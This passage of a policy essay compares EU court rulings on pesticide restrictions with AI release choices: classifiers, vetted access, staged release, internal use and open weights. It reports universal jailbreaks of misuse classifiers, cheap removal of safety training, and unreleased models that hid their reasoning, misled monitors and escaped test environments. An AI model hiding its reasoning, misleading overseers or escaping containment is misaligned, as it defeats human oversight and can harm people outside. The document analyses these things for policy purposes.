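A second measure in the same essay better indicates how far Anthropic thinks it can go by itself. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times sees the gap as a sign of competitive pressure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate and wants the company to stop rather than slow down.

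Lifland is more favourable to the waiting period than to the delay of pretraining. He estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends would push it back by about two months. He still considers that too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

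## Choosing a restriction no heavier than the risk requires

A developer or regulator can calculate a break-even probability only if someone is willing to quantify the danger. EU judges rarely have such numbers. When a company asks them to annul a precautionary measure as too heavy, they look at what the authority knew and ask whether the measure was suitable, necessary and balanced. On 17 May 2018 the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled on two pesticide restrictions that the European Commission had adopted less than three months apart, upholding one and annulling most of the other.

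### Two pesticide rulings on one day

*Bayer CropScience v Commission*, decided by the General Court of the European Union in 2018, concerned three neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through the whole plant. The EU had approved them between 2006 and 2008. Misuse of products containing them then led to losses of honeybee colonies, and in March 2012 two studies in *Science* concluded that ordinary levels of two of the substances could considerably affect bee colonies' survival. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess the risk. In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks from several uses, such as from dust that drifts when farmers sow treated seed. For many other risks it lacked the data to reach a conclusion.

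In May 2013 the Commission banned most uses on about 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers, and all use by amateurs. It made exceptions for greenhouses and for spraying after flowering. The manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued and lost on every point. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in May 2021 (judgment available on the legal database BAILII).

The other case, *BASF Agro v Commission*, was about fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF. In August 2013 the Commission had limited its use to greenhouses and the seeds of a few vegetables. According to the press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (General Court of the European Union, 2018), the judges annulled these limits because the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting. They accepted BASF's argument that this omission breached the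 precautionary principle, which was also the basis for the limits.

The Commission did assess the effects of restricting neonicotinoids, though thinly. Five days after EFSA published its findings, officials sent a note asking the responsible commissioner to approve the proposed restrictions. An annex summarised an industry study of what a ban would do to the economy, jobs and the environment. In the note, officials admitted that the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative products, because national governments authorise those. They also reported that environmental groups and a study for the European Parliament favoured a total ban. The General Court took all this as proof that the Commission knew what was at stake on both sides. In the fipronil case, the court found no such assessment.

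An authority can meet this standard without much work. Under paragraph 460 of *Bayer CropScience*, it must have "acquainted itself with the effects, positive and negative" of acting and of not acting, and have taken them into account. It does not need a formal report or precise figures. The judges reasoned that an authority that knew all the consequences would not need precaution, because it could base its decision on certainties.

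BASF gained little from winning. The ban on selling seeds treated with fipronil stayed in force because BASF did not sell treated seeds and so had no right to challenge it. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reported that growers would notice no change, since BASF had decided not to renew its registration of fipronil as a seed treatment.

The appeal in the Bayer case also made the duty to compare effects less certain. Bayer complained that the General Court had "rendered meaningless" the obligation to assess a measure's impact by accepting four bullet points summarising an industry study. The Court of Justice replied that the pesticide regulation requires only an assessment of the risks. It rejected the complaint "even assuming" that a separate duty to examine the effects of action and inaction exists, so it did not decide whether one does. A company therefore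 can't be sure that the reasoning in *BASF Agro* would succeed again in a pesticide review.

The Commission has since set itself a stricter rule. Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, note that its 2017 guidance on lawmaking calls for a proportionate impact assessment "for every decision invoking the precautionary principle". They read this as requiring a formal assessment, which is more than the judges asked for.

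### Whether the restriction would achieve its aim

Bayer and Syngenta argued that the ban might harm the bees it was supposed to protect, because farmers who could no longer buy treated seed would go back to older pesticides, which they would have to spray in higher doses. Nobody had tested those products on bees by the methods EFSA had applied to the neonicotinoids.

This is a serious objection to any restriction on a product with substitutes, and the judges accepted part of it, agreeing in paragraph 512 that the Commission had to expect some farmers to switch. But the companies relied mainly on an economic study that did not examine the replacement products' effects on bees. National governments could also allow banned products for up to 120 days where farmers had no other way to fight a pest, which would limit the switching. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had already suspended some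 uses for years without reporting any damage to the environment or productivity.

The last argument is the weakest. Syngenta objected that the Commission had never investigated the ban's effects, and that "if one does not look one will not find". The General Court answered that the Commission had discussed its plans with the member states several times in early 2013, and could assume from their silence that any bad effects were insignificant. Governments that had already banned the products may not have been eager to look for such effects. Bozzini and Stokes note that much of the court's reasoning about the effects depended on this silence.

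### Whether a milder measure would have worked

The companies proposed several lighter measures, and the Commission had an answer to each:

- Labels and instructions depend on users following them, and authorities can't easily check whether they do.
- Filters on sowing machines let the finest dust through, and Italian researchers had found that this dust could kill many bees.
- Deflectors, which direct the dust away from bees, had an effect that EFSA could not quantify. They also did nothing about nectar, pollen or the droplets that plants exude, all of which can carry the insecticide.
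- Monitoring collects data about a risk but does not prevent it, and only a few countries had set up the monitoring programmes that EU law already required.

The judges found it enough that the Commission could reasonably doubt these measures, and did not decide that the measures would have failed. Where an authority has wide discretion, judges annul its decision only for a manifest error, which means the company's evidence must make the authority's assessment of the facts implausible.

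The ban on amateur use shows how far this goes. Bayer said a survey had found that some 80% of people always or mostly read pesticide labels, but the judges found that the figure in Bayer's own copy was 66%. The other 34% read the labels only sometimes or never, so the Commission could conclude that amateurs were more likely than professionals to misuse the products. The judges conceded that indoor use seemed unlikely to harm bees if people followed the instructions. They still upheld the indoor ban, because some people might take the product outside and because a complete ban gives more certainty than relying on "the conscience of the user". That second reason would justify almost any complete ban. On appeal, the Court of Justice gave a better one. Nobody supervises amateurs, and an authority may consider whether it can enforce a milder rule.

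The Commission also banned the spraying of leaves, which EFSA had not yet assessed. The General Court allowed this if the Commission could reasonably assume a similar risk, and it examined the Commission's grounds quite closely. The Commission first argued that the insecticide moves from the leaves into the pollen. The judges found the evidence for this insufficient, since it was in effect a single study of a different and less toxic neonicotinoid. They accepted the Commission's other argument, that spray falls on the soil and the roots take it up. An authority can therefore extend a restriction to something untested, but it has to explain how a similar risk would arise.

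An authority that prefers a lighter measure may have to defend that choice too. More recently, the Court of Justice ruled on the Commission's re-approval of the insecticide cypermethrin. According to ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, EFSA had identified high risks to honeybees, aquatic organisms, and other insects and their relatives outside the treated fields. PAN Europe, the campaign group that won the case, reports in *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* that EFSA could not identify any safe use under realistic conditions, but the Commission relied on safeguards that nobody had validated, including a 99% reduction in spray drift. In PAN Europe's reading, the Commission may not set aside EFSA's conclusions without strong, evidence-based reasons. PAN Europe is not a neutral source, but its account supports the same lesson as the deflectors,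 that someone has to show a lighter safeguard works before it can replace a heavier one.

### Blanket bans, stricter limits and new products

Denmark used to refuse foods with added vitamins or minerals unless the additions met a nutritional need in the Danish population. Too much of some vitamins can be harmful, and in *Commission v Denmark* (2003) the Court of Justice accepted that a government may restrict such foods when scientists are uncertain about their safety. But Denmark applied its rule to every enriched food, whatever risk the added vitamin or mineral posed, and the Court found this disproportionate. Denmark needed to assess the risks of particular additions, and the lack of a nutritional need could not by itself justify a ban.

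The neonicotinoid ban was also broad, but unlike Denmark's blanket ban, it was based on an assessment of particular substances and uses. The Commission allowed uses where bees were less exposed. For example, it permitted treated seed for cereals sown in autumn but not for rapeseed sown at about the same time, because rapeseed later produces flowers that attract bees. Denmark also faced the stricter review that EU judges usually give to national measures.

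An authority may go further than its experts advise if its reason concerns a question the experts have not settled. *Gowan* (2010), a Court of Justice case, concerned the fungicide fenarimol. The scientific assessment had been broadly favourable, but several governments worried that fenarimol might disrupt hormones, and scientists had not yet agreed on how to assess such effects. The Commission approved it for only 18 months and for a short list of crops. The Court found no manifest error in this compromise between refusal and general approval, and the short period meant that the Commission would soon have to review the evidence.

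Of these cases, *Pillbox 38* (2016) comes closest to dealing with a disputed new technology. A British seller of electronic cigarettes challenged the rules in the EU's 2014 tobacco directive. Manufacturers had to notify the authorities six months before selling a new product, limit the strength of the nicotine liquid and the size of the tank, and include a leaflet with warnings. The directive also banned most advertising. The seller argued that such strict rules made no sense because e-cigarettes were much less harmful than tobacco and might help smokers quit.

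The Court of Justice upheld all of these rules. Experts disagreed about the health effects of e-cigarettes and about whether they would lead young people to nicotine, but lawmakers were allowed to act before those questions were settled. The rules were far easier to defend than a ban would have been because they left the products on sale. The argument that e-cigarettes might replace something worse did little to help the seller's case. If e-cigarettes do help many people stop smoking, a rule that makes them less attractive harms health as well as revenue, and the Court left lawmakers to weigh that harm.

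### How much economic loss counts

A company's losses seldom invalidate a measure that a court has found suitable and necessary. In paragraph 587 of *Bayer CropScience*, the General Court held that protecting the environment "takes precedence over economic considerations" and can justify even substantial losses for particular companies. It had taken the same position on public health in *Pfizer*. Syngenta claimed at least €367.9 million in damages and received nothing. The judges did note that the companies could still export the insecticides and sell them for some uses in the EU, so the restrictions had not destroyed their business.

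Critics doubt that the balance question constrains authorities much, because the authority chooses how to compare costs and benefits, it may treat silence as evidence that the costs are small, and a court will intervene only if the result is manifestly inappropriate. Denmark lost because it had not distinguished between risks, and the Commission lost on fipronil because it had not compared costs and benefits at all. The judges in these cases never struck down a measure because they found that its costs outweighed a real danger.

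Bozzini and Stokes add that an authority can influence the uncertainty it later relies on. EFSA had between five and eight months to assess the neonicotinoids, depending on the starting date, and finished before new guidance on testing was ready. The companies said this haste was why EFSA could not exclude a number of risks. The General Court replied that waiting for the guidance would have delayed any protection. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that the Commission's political choice about speed partly shaped the scientific finding it then received.

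One defence of the judges' deference is that politicians, not courts, should decide which risks a society runs. Leonelli mainly studies cases in which someone claims that a measure protects too little rather than too much, and she finds the same reluctance to intervene there. The real dispute in such cases is whether an uncertain risk is worth running, and she thinks the Court of Justice has understandably stayed out of it. Deference therefore helps lax authorities as well as strict ones.

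This defence is persuasive for the final choice, but less so for the evidence gathered for it. A judge can check whether officials asked the governments that had already banned an insecticide how their farmers fared, without taking a view on the value of bees. Even if courts will not weigh the evidence themselves, they could at least insist that the authority collect adequate evidence.

### Whether authorities treat like cases alike

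The Commission's guidelines on precaution also require consistency. Syngenta complained that the Commission had approved another insecticide, chlorantraniliprole, in November 2013 without applying the newer science it had used against the neonicotinoids. The General Court agreed that the products were similar in that both kill insects and can harm bees. But the manufacturer of chlorantraniliprole had completed its application by 2007, so the older and weaker rules still applied to it, while the neonicotinoids were under review because of new studies. The court added that one example would not prove a general practice.

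The decision is legally sound, since an applicant needs to know in advance which data to collect. But it does little to protect bees, because the date of an application has no effect on how toxic a product is.

Syngenta also objected that the Commission had treated three different substances in the same way. It lost on this point too, because EFSA had found largely the same risks and the same gaps in the data for all three, and because Syngenta had not identified any restriction on its own product that was justified only by the risks of the other two. A company that claims its product is safer than similar ones has to identify the specific restriction that should not apply to that product.

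### Questions for a release decision

These cases all concern pesticides, foods or e-cigarettes, so they apply to AI models only by analogy, which a court might not accept. But they suggest what a careful decision should contain. Suppose the developer whose biology tests gave mixed results wants to publish its model's weights, and a regulator with the necessary powers is considering a six-month ban on publication.

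The regulator should list the lighter safeguards it considered and explain what danger each would leave, as the Commission did with the filters and deflectors. This is fairly easy for open weights, since a misuse classifier offers no protection there and a licence that prohibits weapons work has the same weakness as a pesticide label. If the company only wanted to offer the model through its own service, the regulator would need evidence that the classifier was too weak, and the company would need evidence that it worked. A claim that the classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests would be about as weak as the one about cypermethrin and spray drift if no skilled outsiders had tried to get past it.

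After *BASF Agro*, a regulator is in the worst position if it never considered the harm of withholding the model. It could write a short note, without exact figures, on who wants the weights, which of those people could manage with access through the company's service, what the others would use instead, and what might happen if the regulator did nothing. It should not infer from silence that the harm is small, because researchers who never received a model can't report what they would have discovered with it. It would do better to ask several laboratories what they planned to do with the weights.

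The note should also cover marginal risk, since the restriction may fail the suitability test if attackers can download a similar model elsewhere. Bayer and Syngenta lost a similar argument because they had no data on the substitutes. An AI company could often get such data by running the same biology tests on its competitors' open-weight models, then give the regulator the results.

The regulator has to treat similar models alike. If it let a competitor publish the weights of a model with similar test results last month, it has to explain why it is restricting this one. New evidence or a real difference in what the two models can do would be a good reason. EU judges might also accept that the competitor had applied under older rules. That explanation would settle the legal complaint, but the new restriction would be less useful because a comparable model would still be in circulation.

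The regulator might also want to cover the developer's other models. An order against every model above a certain size, made without assessing what those models can do, would resemble the Danish rule on vitamins. The regulator would have a better case for including a smaller version trained on the larger model's answers, even if nobody had tested it yet. The regulator could explain how the dangerous knowledge might have passed between the models, much as the Commission explained how sprayed insecticide reaches the roots.

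A developer or regulator can ask the same questions as the judges but should apply a stricter standard. Courts ask whether a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" because they are reviewing someone else's decision and do not want to take it over. A company that applied only this standard to its own restriction could justify almost anything between a warning label and a permanent ban. It has the test results and knows its own costs better than any judge would, so it should ask directly whether a lighter safeguard would protect people equally well.

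## Release options between full access and none

A company can choose from several safeguards that are less restrictive than withholding its model. The table lists the main options, from least to most restrictive, for a company that runs the model on its own servers.

| Option | Risk it removes | Cost to legitimate users | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General access with monitoring | Repeated misuse, once staff notice it | Less privacy | It can close accounts but can't take back answers |
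| Misuse classifiers | Most dangerous requests, unless attackers get past the classifier | Some harmless requests blocked | Yes, often within weeks |
| Vetted users only | Misuse by anyone who fails the vetting | Everyone else gets a weaker model or none | Yes, by widening or withdrawing access |
| Staged release | Harm that shows up at an early stage | Most people wait longer | It can stop between stages |
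| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Nobody outside can use the model | It can release later but can't undo what the model did inside |
| No deployment | Misuse and accidents in use, though not theft | Everyone loses the model | It can deploy later |

The order is only rough, because a strict classifier may burden a virologist more than waiting a month for unrestricted access would, and because companies usually combine several options.

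### Monitoring

A company that relies on monitoring lets everyone use the model, searches the records for misuse and bans the people responsible. Monitoring is better at preventing a repeat attack than a first one. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company spent ten days closing accounts and warning the targets, but that the hackers still got into a small number of the organisations. Stopping attackers only after some have succeeded may be tolerable for fraud or spam, but not for a biological weapon, because the first successful attack could be catastrophic.

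Monitoring reduces users' privacy. As described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on its most capable class of models, even for business customers. It wanted to catch attacks spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that its classifiers had blocked. It promised not to train new models on the data and to log all employee access to it. A hospital or law firm with strict duties of confidentiality might still be unable to accept those terms.

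Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a milder arrangement the company has since planned. Automated monitoring will run on data that stay in the customer's own systems, so the customer won't have to let Anthropic keep the data. If this catches attacks equally well, the 30-day rule will no longer be necessary, as EU judges use that word.

### What misuse classifiers cost

The best published measurements of a classifier's drawbacks come from Anthropic's own researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports tests of a system that screens both users' questions and the model's answers. The system cut the success rate of a set of artificially generated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of real users' requests, an increase small enough to be due to chance. In a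 public contest soon afterwards, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of only 0.05% on real traffic. They used a classifier that needs little computing to read every exchange and a more demanding one to check only the suspicious ones. Together these took about a fortieth of the computing that their baseline classifier needed. With computing needs this low, a company can hardly argue that a classifier is disproportionate because it costs too much to run.

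Even when the average refusal rate is low, a classifier may wrongly refuse a large share of requests in one field. Suppose that 2% of all requests concern biology and that every wrongful refusal falls on those requests. An overall wrongful refusal rate of 0.38% would then mean that the classifier wrongly refuses 19% of biology questions. Most users would never notice a safeguard that a biology student runs into regularly. To show that its classifier is proportionate, a company should therefore publish the wrongful refusal rate for people who work in the restricted field.

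Safeguards can affect some users much more than others, as they did with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to everyone on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. When they detect such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic had set the classifiers to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry. It admitted that this was too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

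A weaker answer from Opus 4.8 burdens users much less than a refusal, and it probably gave many of them what they needed. But Anthropic soon decided that it had been blocking far too much, and in August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

These drawbacks would not be justified if attackers could easily get around the classifiers. Before the June release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short trial. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to the model under a US government export-control order. It restored access around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that prompted the order "in over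 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

A thousand hours of testing missed a weakness in Fable 5's safeguard that someone else found almost immediately. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could switch Fable 5 off, repair the safeguard and switch it back on in under three weeks. Companies can be less cautious with a hosted model because they can make this kind of repair after release.

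### Vetted users and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners that got access for defensive security work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

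Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Automated tests of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had run another faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. The developers of all three programs had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement.

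An attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's ability to produce exploits as a main reason for its limited release. They were most worried that it could turn separate flaws into a complete attack.

Outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compares the claims with results on about fifteen benchmarks and concludes that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. But the AISI tests also found that the model could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals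 Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

The model's ability was therefore much less in doubt than the biological ability of Claude Opus 4 had been a year earlier. Anthropic was uncertain how soon attackers would get a similar model elsewhere and how much damage they would do with it. It expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

Giving defenders a head start is a particularly good reason to restrict access at first in computer security, because a fix removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Defenders can use a few months of exclusive access to make the later release safer. They could do much less in that time in biology, since a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

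The restriction also harmed organisations that were left out. A hospital's security team that was not on the list, for example, could not check its software with the model, although it would face the same attackers later. Some of the partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so being chosen may also have given them a commercial advantage. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and in October it opened a verification programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply. An application process is easier to defend than an invitation list because a team that Anthropic overlooked can ask to be considered.

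Anthropic moved from this restricted release to a public one in nine weeks. In April it had planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which Anthropic published before the June release, said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. The change was consistent with Anthropic's plan, since it had always said it would widen access once it had better safeguards. Still, the suspension three days after the launch is a reason to suspect that it had moved too soon.

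### The terms for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

By November, Anthropic was selling one model on two sets of terms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for either security work or the life sciences.

Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A vetted laboratory therefore pays nothing extra for the less restricted version, though it must apply for access. Mythos Preview had cost $25 for input and $125 for output.

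Anthropic also published limited evidence of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The company attributes this small gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But a security researcher can learn almost nothing from the comparison, because Anthropic gave only the Mythos score for the cybersecurity and protein-design tests.

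Limiting some abilities to vetted users is a proportionate restriction for most people. Someone writing software or analysing a company's accounts loses almost nothing, and a vaccine laboratory can apply for the abilities it needs. The restriction is harder on independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. It also makes approved accounts a target, since an attacker who steals one gets the less restricted model.

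### Staged release and GPT-2

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few people or publishes a weaker version first, then releases more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI made the idea well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters, and withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion. Two intermediate versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

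OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study its risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so the last stage added little danger from more credible text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

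By then the restriction was no longer preventing much. In August 2019, six months after the announcement, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of donated computing. Anyone could then download a close equivalent of the withheld model.

Machine-written propaganda was also slow to do the damage OpenAI had feared. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its much more capable later models, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, and that people's limited demand for them keeps them from spreading further. OpenAI had concentrated on how easily the model could write a fake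 article and had much less evidence about whether anyone would read it.

The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model lasted nine months, had a clear end and did little to hinder researchers. The common charge that it proves AI companies raise false alarms is therefore too harsh. But GPT-2 is a fair warning about threat models, because a company can measure an ability correctly and still be wrong about the harm if some other step is what limits the attacker.

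### Keeping a finished model inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic temporarily stopped releasing new models to the general public. Amodei explained that the company had paused general releases "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which did not meet the standard that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This pause was separate from the decision to delay pretraining. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring.

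In June Anthropic dealt with imperfect classifiers by making them too broad, and in the autumn it accepted a delay instead. Either response can be proportionate, depending on the classifier's flaw. If the classifier misses some dangerous topics, the company can block more topics and release the model anyway. If skilled attackers can disable it with a jailbreak, blocking more topics only inconveniences honest users, and the company has to hold the model back or restrict it to people it trusts. To judge whether the pause was necessary, outsiders would need to know which problem Anthropic had.

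Some employees think a pause of this kind may have to become permanent. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They said some models hid their reasoning or gave their human monitors a misleading account of it. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, but they disagreed about what to do. Some think the problem can be fixed, some would keep future models for internal use, and others would stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and the companies have not published the tests, so the article is better evidence of how worried staff are than of what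 the models can do.

Keeping a model internal is still risky because its developer becomes its heaviest user. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Customers can't misuse a model they can't reach, but thieves can still steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model may take harmful actions of its own. Those actions can affect people who never chose to use the model. According to Johnson, models from several companies escaped from internal test environments during the summer of 2026, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing their assigned goals.

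*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) adds two longer-term dangers of internal use. A company could use its secret models to automate its own research, so that capabilities grow faster than anyone outside realises. It could also gain great economic or political power over people who don't know what it has built. Public release lets thousands of critics find faults the company missed, as the June jailbreak showed. A company that uses a model only internally loses that check and keeps the model's benefits for itself.

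Whether internal use is safer than a guarded release depends on the danger. Keeping the model inside the company removes nearly all of the risk that a stranger will ask it for help with a pathogen. But it also leaves the model running among the company's own servers and research code, where it is most likely to break out of its test environment.

A company can avoid most of these dangers by not deploying the model, even internally. The stored weights can still be stolen, so it would have to guard or delete them. It would also lose the model's help with defence. If Anthropic had locked Mythos Preview away in April, the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD might well still be there. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Less drastically, a company might withhold a model only until it can monitor it well enough to study it.

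### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer use any of these options, and users can easily remove even the model's safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed it from the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with a single graphics processor and less than $200. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.

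OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It planned to publish them in early summer but postponed the release twice, the first time for reasons unrelated to safety. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the second delay to allow more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 5 August.

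Any user could retrain the model, so testing it in its ordinary state would have proved little. OpenAI's researchers therefore acted as attackers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how they trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and then to perform as well as possible on tasks relevant to biological threats, with access to a web browser. In a separate experiment, they trained it to solve hacking challenges.

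Even after this treatment, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, which came mainly from Chinese companies. OpenAI concluded that it could release the weights. Outside reviewers had made 22 recommendations about the tests, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

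This method comes close to a workable rule-out standard for open weights. OpenAI had to make a serious attempt to produce the dangerous version of the model and show that that version fell short of a fixed level, but it didn't have to prove the model harmless in every possible use.

The result assumes that the training methods of 2025 show what the weights can do, and that o3 was below the threshold. Either assumption could prove wrong later. People will go on combining the same weights with better methods and tools for years. OpenAI was also unsure where the threshold lay, since three weeks before publishing gpt-oss it had treated ChatGPT agent as High without definite evidence. A company could allow for both problems by requiring the worst-case version to fall well below the threshold instead of just below it.

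In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight misuse classifiers built from its gpt-oss models. A developer writes a policy, and the classifier decides whether a piece of text breaks it. The classifiers help a company that wants to run an open model responsibly, but they don't stop a user who runs the model without them.

### Whether precaution should hold open models back

Defenders of open models argue that precaution treats these models unfairly. Researchers can study open weights in ways that a hosted service does not allow, hospitals can run them without sending patient data to anyone, and small companies can build on them without depending on a competitor. Defenders also question how large the danger is. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examined research on misuse in areas such as biological weapons and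 cyberattacks, and found that most of it did not establish how much risk open models add to what people can already do with a search engine or other existing tools.

Those who would withhold the most capable models argue that a company can correct a needless delay but not a mistaken release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) conclude that some models will soon be too risky to open-source. They suggest other ways to get many of the same benefits, such as giving vetted researchers deeper access.

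Irreversibility can greatly increase the expected harm from releasing a model. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and that if it does, the expected harm is $100 million for each month it is available. If the company hosts the model, notices the problem after three months and withdraws it, the expected harm is $30 million. If the company publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them, and if people use them for two years the expected harm is $240 million, eight times as much.

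But suppose another developer will publish an equally dangerous model six months later anyway. The first company is then responsible only for the harm in those six months, or $60 million, which is twice the figure for the hosted model. The case for withholding open weights is therefore strong for a model that is far ahead of other open models and much weaker for one that catches up with them. This is why OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its Chinese competitors. As with other arguments based on marginal risk, the weakness is that each developer can use the others' releases to justify its own.

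Defenders of open release have their strongest case when precaution becomes a demand for proof that open weights are safe in every use, because nobody could supply that proof. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

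Developers can also build one safeguard into the weights themselves by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology texts for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, with no visible loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have that information. OpenAI also filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss.

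A developer with mixed biology results therefore has a better option than publishing its model's weights immediately or withholding them forever. It could offer the model through its own service with a classifier, spend the next few months training the most dangerous version it can, and publish the weights only if that version falls clearly short of the threshold. Otherwise, it could filter the data for its next model and try to publish that one instead. Users who need open weights would wait some months, but the developer would learn how dangerous the model could become before a release it couldn't undo.

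## What regulators can require or block, and how courts review it

Companies themselves made nearly all the release decisions described so far. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to overrule them. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can test a model, demand safeguards and tell the developer to take the model off the EU market. American law mostly requires developers to publish information, so people there who want to stop a model have begun going to court.

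### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception, but must supply the arguments itself.

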